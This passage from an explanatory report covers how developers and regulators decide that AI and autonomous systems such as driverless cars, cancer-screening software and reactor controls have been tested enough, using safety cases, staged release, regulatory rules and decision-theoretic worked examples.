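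According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, the new file made the program check 21 values, but the code that called the program supplied only 20. The program crashed when it looked for the missing value in memory it should not have read. Earlier files of the same type had worked since March because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never needed that value. CrowdStrike's tests had also accepted anything there. Several safe releases therefore provided no evidence about whether the first file to use the 21st value would work.

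CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its main program, but its configuration files went to everyone at once. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the correction and someone had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 0.1 percent of the affected machines, the file would have crashed about 8,500 of them, and the fault would have been obvious within minutes. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files.

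### What earlier evidence is worth after an update

Developers update learned systems often, and some of the old evidence no longer applies after each change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much still applies. It starts with the car from the earlier example, which needed 69 million miles without a death because its developer was already 90 percent sure of its design. The developer then releases a new version and wants to make the same claim about it.

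| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1 percent doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one therefore adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With a 20 percent doubt, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, even though the developer already has the old record. This is because the calculation includes no separate prior confidence in the new version's design. It relies only on the comparison with the old version, and an 80 percent chance of being no worse is weak support. A developer with independent evidence about the new version should include it in the calculation.

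The method also applies when the car stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Dangerous situations make up 14 percent of the total in winter and 9 percent in summer. The paper assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car. A thousand winter situations without a failure then count as about 120 in summer, and there is a limit to how much even a very long winter record can raise confidence. This is more useful than discarding the old evidence, but how much that evidence counts depends on the assumed probabilities. The paper leaves changes to the car itself for later work.

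Engineers also have to decide which tests to repeat after a change. In conventional software, they can trace which other parts use the changed code and retest those. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so they usually rerun all the stored tests and compare the versions case by case. If both versions fail 100 of 10,000 tests, the failure rate is the same, but 60 of the new version's failures may be regressions, meaning tests that the old version passed. Regressions are a good place to look for new faults. If all 60 involve cyclists at night, the developer knows to test that situation next. It can then run the new version silently alongside the old one before releasing it to a small part of the fleet.

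### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device again before the manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This can cause long delays for software that improves every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

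The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a mammography program for a new kind of scanner. It then sets out a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the program, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

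The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later version follows the protocol and meets its targets, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review. For instance, a plan for new scanners would not let the manufacturer turn a program that assists radiologists into one that replaces them.

The manufacturer thus commits to a standard before it knows the result, so it cannot choose a test that the new version happens to pass. But if each version may detect 1 percentage point fewer cancers than the last, five updates could lower detection from 90 to 85 percent, so it is safer to compare every version with the one the FDA first reviewed. A protocol that uses only stored images will also not show whether radiologists respond differently to the new version.

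### Where staged release is a poor substitute for earlier testing

The woman in San Francisco had not agreed to take part in a test, and pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot choose to avoid driverless taxis. Defenders of road testing reply that pedestrians have not agreed to the risks of human driving either, and that people will die if a safer car is delayed. This argument is strong once there is evidence that the car is safer, but the early stages of release exist because that evidence is missing. Until then, regulators have to decide on the public's behalf, and they cannot do so properly if a company leaves out the most important fact about a crash.

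Small steps also give little protection when a single failure is catastrophic. Suppose a control system at a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. Installing it at one plant instead of 1,000 reduces the expected deaths from 100 a year to 0.1. But an accident at that one plant would still kill 1,000 people, and a safe year there would provide almost no evidence that the other plants would be safe.

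Some releases cannot be reversed. A company can switch off a language model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define the trained network, anyone can copy them, and the company no longer controls who uses the model or how much. It can give a few users access first, but publishing the weights then makes the model permanently available to everyone. Even when an agent is hosted, switching it off does not recover data it has already leaked or deleted.

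Staged release works best when failures are frequent enough to appear in a small group, quickly noticed, limited in their effects and correctable. CrowdStrike's faulty file met most of these conditions, so even a brief first stage would have prevented nearly all the damage. A cancer-screening program does not meet most of them, because a missed tumour may take two years to appear, and by then a developer that expanded every month would have given the program to everyone. The limits of staged release are even clearer for a reactor protection system. If each reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a first release to ten reactors would produce about ten demands in a year, compared with the 4,603 needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. Engineers therefore have to simulate those demands before connecting the system to a reactor.

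## How developers and regulators decide that testing is sufficient

After simulations, track tests and trials, developers and regulators have to decide whether the evidence justifies deploying the system. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to justify deploying a driverless car. The developers Waymo, Aurora and Gatik organise their evidence as a safety case, and new international rules for cars require one. Regulators in medicine and defence mostly use other methods.

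### A safety case for one claim

A safety case starts from a claim that is narrow enough to check. Suppose a company wants to run 20 driverless taxis in a city where human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. It claims that the current version of its car will have a lower rate over the next 500,000 miles, at up to 50 km/h and in any weather except snow. The table sets out the company's argument, using evidence made up for this example.

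| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tests include the situations found in the city | Recordings of 300,000 miles of local traffic | Some situations are too rare to appear in them |
| The car handles those situations well | Closed-loop simulation predicts 0.8 injury crashes per million miles | The simulator may be too optimistic |
| The real car behaves like the simulated one | Paired runs on a closed track | The track can reproduce only some situations |
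| Real traffic reveals no further problems | 200,000 supervised miles without an injury | The safety driver may have prevented one |
| The car stops safely after a crash or fault | Deliberate faults, and drills with remote staff | The staff knew about the drills in advance |

None of this evidence would be enough alone. By the 3/n rule, 200,000 miles without an injury are compatible with as many as 15 injury crashes per million miles, about four times the human rate of 3.8. The simulated rate is 0.8, which the engineers double to 1.6 to allow for simulator errors. They add 0.2 for hardware faults and guess that unfamiliar situations will add between 0.1 and 1.5. The highest total is 3.3, which is below the human rate.

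The conclusion depends heavily on the guess about unfamiliar situations. A reviewer who thought unfamiliar situations could add 2.5 would get a total of 4.3 and reject the claim. More supervised driving might settle this disagreement by showing how often the car meets something that is missing from the recordings, but more simulations would not. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn an argument, and a good safety case lists its defeaters.

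The limit of 500,000 miles is also part of the argument. If each taxi drives 4,000 miles a month, the fleet will reach the limit in just over six months. At a rate of 3.3 injury crashes per million miles, the company should expect one or two in that time. If the argument is badly wrong and the true rate is 10, it should expect five.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's release criteria

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that he was its primary author. The standard sets out what a safety case should cover but does not prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. According to the National Academies, every safety claim needs both evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

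The standard also connects the safety case to what happens after release. Developers link particular claims to measurements, each with a threshold. The taxi company might record how often its cars encounter an object they cannot classify and set the threshold at once in 10,000 miles. If the rate exceeds that, the guess about unfamiliar situations is no longer justified, and the company has to revise its case even if nobody has been hurt.

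Waymo's release criteria are more specific. Favarò and colleagues describe twelve, which fall roughly into three groups:

- **Faults and attacks:** system safety, cybersecurity, and verification and validation.
- **Driving:** collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, blocked traffic and stranded cars, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries.
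- **Handling of known problems:** assessment of software bugs, management of remaining risks, and monitoring of cars in service.

Waymo uses several criteria that cover each other's weaknesses. In the collision avoidance tests, another road user creates a dangerous situation, and engineers compare the car's response with that of a modeled human driver, such as one who is attentive and unimpaired. These tests do not show how often such situations occur, so Waymo also predicts an overall collision rate. A car with a low overall rate could still have a rare, deadly fault, so Waymo examines severe situations separately and tracks how often its engineers discover new kinds of severe situation. If discoveries become rare despite continued searching, there are probably fewer left to find.

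Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one number, because its researchers think the total risk cannot yet be fully quantified. It also has no fixed rule that one criterion outranks the others. Weighing the results together helps avoid rejecting acceptable cars. If each of twelve independent tests wrongly failed an acceptable car 10 percent of the time, the car would fail at least one test 72 percent of the time. But weighing results also lets reviewers excuse a failure that should have stopped the release. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked deployments in the past.

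Three groups of employees take part in the decision. The expert in charge of each method reports its results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release for fewer miles, exclude dense fog, or allow more driving in one city than in another. These options let it reduce exposure where the evidence is weak, rather than only approve or reject the release.

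Waymo has not published all the targets that the twelve results have to meet. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Until they do, outsiders can see what kinds of evidence Waymo collects but cannot check whether its targets are strict enough.

### Arguing towards a decision already made

A company that has promised its investors a launch date wants to conclude that its system is safe enough to deploy. Its safety case may mislead even if every statement in it is true, because the company chose which tests to run and which doubts to investigate.

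This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and that they had treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger.

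Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who develop and run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the approach behind these reviews. But everyone involved in this process works for Waymo and has an interest in its success. An outside reviewer with the power to demand further tests would be a stronger safeguard, especially one who asked which results would have stopped the release.

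Another criticism is that even an honest safety case could support too weak a claim. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that in practice this means a car is not dangerous enough to recall, and that acceptable safety requires more.

Fixed pass/fail tests would leave less room for argument than a safety case, but developers can design a car to pass them. A car that always brakes for the same dummy on the same track may not brake for a child on a scooter. Regulators can reduce both problems by requiring a safety case and choosing some of the tests themselves.

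### What the rules demand before use

The rules differ in who makes the decision and what the developer has to show.

| Rules | Who decides | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | National approval authority | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human's |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government | The car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it |
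| US medical-device review | FDA | The device is equivalent to one already sold, or there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| EU AI Act | The developer itself, for most of the high-risk uses listed | The system meets the Act's requirements, including tests against thresholds set in advance |
| US military operational testing | Defence officials, with independent reports to Congress | Major systems are effective and suitable for combat |

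#### Cars

The UN's vehicle forum voted for its automated driving rules on 24 June 2026, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. The other is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

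The binding version is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an estimate of about a month from the article's publication.

Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, pass audits of how they manage safety, and monitor their cars after release. The rules contain no numerical pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation instead has general requirements, such as that the car's driving must not cause a collision. Authorities can examine the evidence, including whether the simulations are credible, and demand more tests, so how much testing a manufacturer needs will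 depend partly on the authority. Officials were still drafting guidance on interpreting the rules in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country that cannot adopt the template must explain why in writing. Sidley, a law firm, thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it. States can still impose conditions. In California, for example, Waymo needed the Department of Motor Vehicles to approve a larger operational design domain in November 2025.

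Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised car drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

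#### Medical devices and other AI systems

The FDA's requirements depend on a device's risk and on what is already on the market. For most AI devices sold in the US, the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold there. Tests on stored images are often enough to show this, so a mammography program can enter clinics without a randomised trial like MASAI. The highest-risk devices normally need clinical evidence of their own. In either case, a change control plan can allow some later updates without another application.

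The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds that they define in advance. The developer chooses the thresholds, which have to suit the system's purpose. A trial in real conditions is optional. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets conditions for such trials before release, for listed uses such as hiring:

- The developer submits a plan to a national authority for approval.
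- Participants give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and can withdraw at any time.
- People can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The trial lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of up to six more.

These conditions protect participants well, but they exclude some of the most informative tests, because nobody can reverse a collision and a developer cannot get consent from every pedestrian. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle legislation, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides a procedure for approving fully automated cars.

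#### Military systems

US law generally prevents a major weapons programme from moving to full production until it has completed operational testing. Since the 1980s, a Pentagon office that does not run the programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has approved the test plans and told Congress whether the tests were adequate.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. The law still required testing, but the order left about half as many staff to check whether the tests were adequate. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, which is why the independent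 office was created.

### The National Academies' advice to the Air Force

In their 2023 report for the Air Force, the National Academies set no fixed amount of testing, because how much is enough depends on how urgently the force needs the system, how it will be used, how predictable it has to be, and what could go wrong. They counted missed opportunities among the risks, and wanted caution to guide the Air Force without unduly constraining it.

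The report distinguishes three kinds of AI. A route planner inside a larger system has little contact with users, so engineers can test much of it on its own. A logistics program combines several parts and needs tests of the whole. An aircraft system that shares decisions with its pilot needs tests of how the two work together, which are the hardest to design because the person is part of the system.

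The committee also held that users, as much as developers and testers, help determine how much testing is enough. Users will compare the new system with the one they had. Suppose analysts miss 10 percent of vehicles in satellite photographs without a program and 6 percent with it. They might accept the program despite its errors. But if it also doubles the number of civilian lorries they report as military targets, it puts civilians at risk, so the analysts' approval should not decide whether the testing is sufficient.

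This advice identifies the right considerations but leaves commanders to decide how to weigh them, with little Air Force experience to draw on. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and acquiring AI capabilities, and that, apart from possible secret programmes, it had not yet bought any modern AI through its usual process for major systems.

### Three positions on when to release

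Some people want developers to prove their systems are safe before release, as drug manufacturers must. They argue that pedestrians gain little from a company's launch and have not agreed to the risk. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a writer on automated driving who says regulators would surely have halted a drug trial after as many deaths. But drug companies test their products on people before approval, under supervision and with consent, so the comparison is a better argument for strictly controlling early trials than for requiring proof of safety before anyone is exposed.

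This position is strongest when developers can test the dangerous situation without endangering anyone, as they can with simulated reactor shutdowns. It is harder to defend for cars, because showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

Another view is that developers should release a system once it is better than the people it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by modelling American road deaths over several decades under different release policies. One policy allowed driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, while others waited until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the futures they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

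A simplified example shows why. Suppose driverless cars would cover a distance over which human drivers kill 4,000 people a year. A car that is 10 percent safer saves 400 lives a year. After five years on the road it has become 75 percent safer and saves 3,000 a year. Over ten years, early release saves

5 × 400 + 5 × 3,000 = 17,000 lives

A company that keeps its cars on test tracks might need the full ten years to make them 75 percent safer, and the cars would save no lives during that time.

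The result assumes that release makes the cars improve faster and that the car is 10 percent safer. If simulation and supervised driving could produce the same improvement in five years, early release would save only the first 2,000 lives. If the car is instead 20 percent more dangerous, five years of early release would cause 4,000 more deaths. When release does not speed up improvement, early release therefore saves lives on average only if the developer is more than two-thirds sure that the car is safer.

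Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers kill 3,000 vehicle occupants and 1,000 pedestrians, while driverless cars would kill 2,400 and 1,200. Total deaths would fall by 10 percent, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 20 percent. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore requires more than a lower total risk. The car should also be soundly engineered, and it should not shift risk unfairly onto some people or drive in ways that would count as negligent.

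The remaining position is to release in stages under a safety case. Koopman (2021) calls the basis for this a "positive trust balance", which consists of rigorous engineering, as much validation as is practicable, a strong safety culture and feedback from use. It does not require a proof that nobody can provide, and it allows for error in the developer's estimate. But it relies on the company to act on bad results, which Cruise failed to do promptly after its crash in San Francisco.

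These positions disagree less once the system is specified. The following table compares four examples.

| System | Who bears the risk | Can people undo the harm? | When failures would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in an isolated, backed-up project | The customer | Usually | Within hours or days |
| Driverless taxi | Passengers and other road users | No, but one crash harms few people | Injuries within months, deaths over years |
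| Cancer-screening program | Patients | Not if the cancer has spread | After up to two years |
| Reactor protection system | People living nearby | No | Possibly after decades |

Early release is easy to justify for the coding agent because the customer accepts the risk and can restore the files. For the reactor, even supporters of staged release should want a demonstration first, because a small release would provide almost no evidence. The main dispute is over systems like the taxi, whose failures appear soon enough to learn from but harm other people.

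### What another month of testing is worth

Decision theorists have a way to work out whether more testing is worthwhile. A test is useful only if it might change the decision, so its value is the expected harm that the changed decision would avoid. If a test can only confirm what the developer will do anyway, it has no value for that decision. For a test that may reveal a dangerous fault, another month is worthwhile if

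P(fault) × P(test finds it) × harm avoided > cost of testing + cost of delay

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new driverless taxi has a serious fault. Another month of testing would find the fault half the time, and the company would then repair it before release. If the taxi went into service with the fault, it would cause $20 million of harm before the company withdrew it, including a monetary value for injuries. The expected harm avoided is

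0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million = $1 million

The month costs $300,000 in testing and $400,000 in delayed benefits, a total of $700,000, so the company should run the test.

If the taxi passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 5.3 percent (0.05/0.95). A second month of testing would then avoid only about $530,000 of expected harm, which is less than the month costs. The company should release the taxi after one month, although it may still have a fault.

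How much testing is sufficient depends on severity. The next table varies severity, keeps every other figure the same, and assumes that each month of testing finds half of any remaining faults.

| Harm if the fault is released | Months of testing worth running |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 0 |
| $20 million | 1 |
| $200 million | 4 |
| $2 billion | 8 |

The amount of testing needed grows much more slowly than the potential harm, because every successful month halves the odds that a fault remains. A small release can also replace some testing. In the first row, if the company released the system to only a tenth of the fleet and this reduced the harm from $20 million to $2 million, it would no longer need the extra month. This works only if harm falls with the size of the release, which would not be true for a reactor.

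Delay can also do harm. If the taxi were likely to prevent many injuries, waiting a month might cost $1 million instead of $400,000, which would be more than the harm avoided by another month of testing. Kalra and Groves make the same argument on a larger scale, and both versions depend on whether the vehicles really are safer.

The company and the public may get different answers from the same formula. If the company would pay for only a quarter of the $20 million in harm, the month of testing would save it an expected $250,000, less than the $300,000 the tests cost. The company would then have a financial reason to skip the testing and release the taxi, even though the testing is worthwhile for the company and the public combined. Regulators can correct this by requiring the test or by making the company pay for more of the harm.

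The table also assumes that more of the same testing will eventually find the fault. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the system has a fault the current tests cannot reveal, such as mishandling a kind of roadworks missing from the simulator, and that this fault would cause $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, and repeating the current tests for another eight months would not reduce it. A different test that found a third of such faults would avoid about $6.7 million of expected harm, so it would be worth running even if it cost $5 million.
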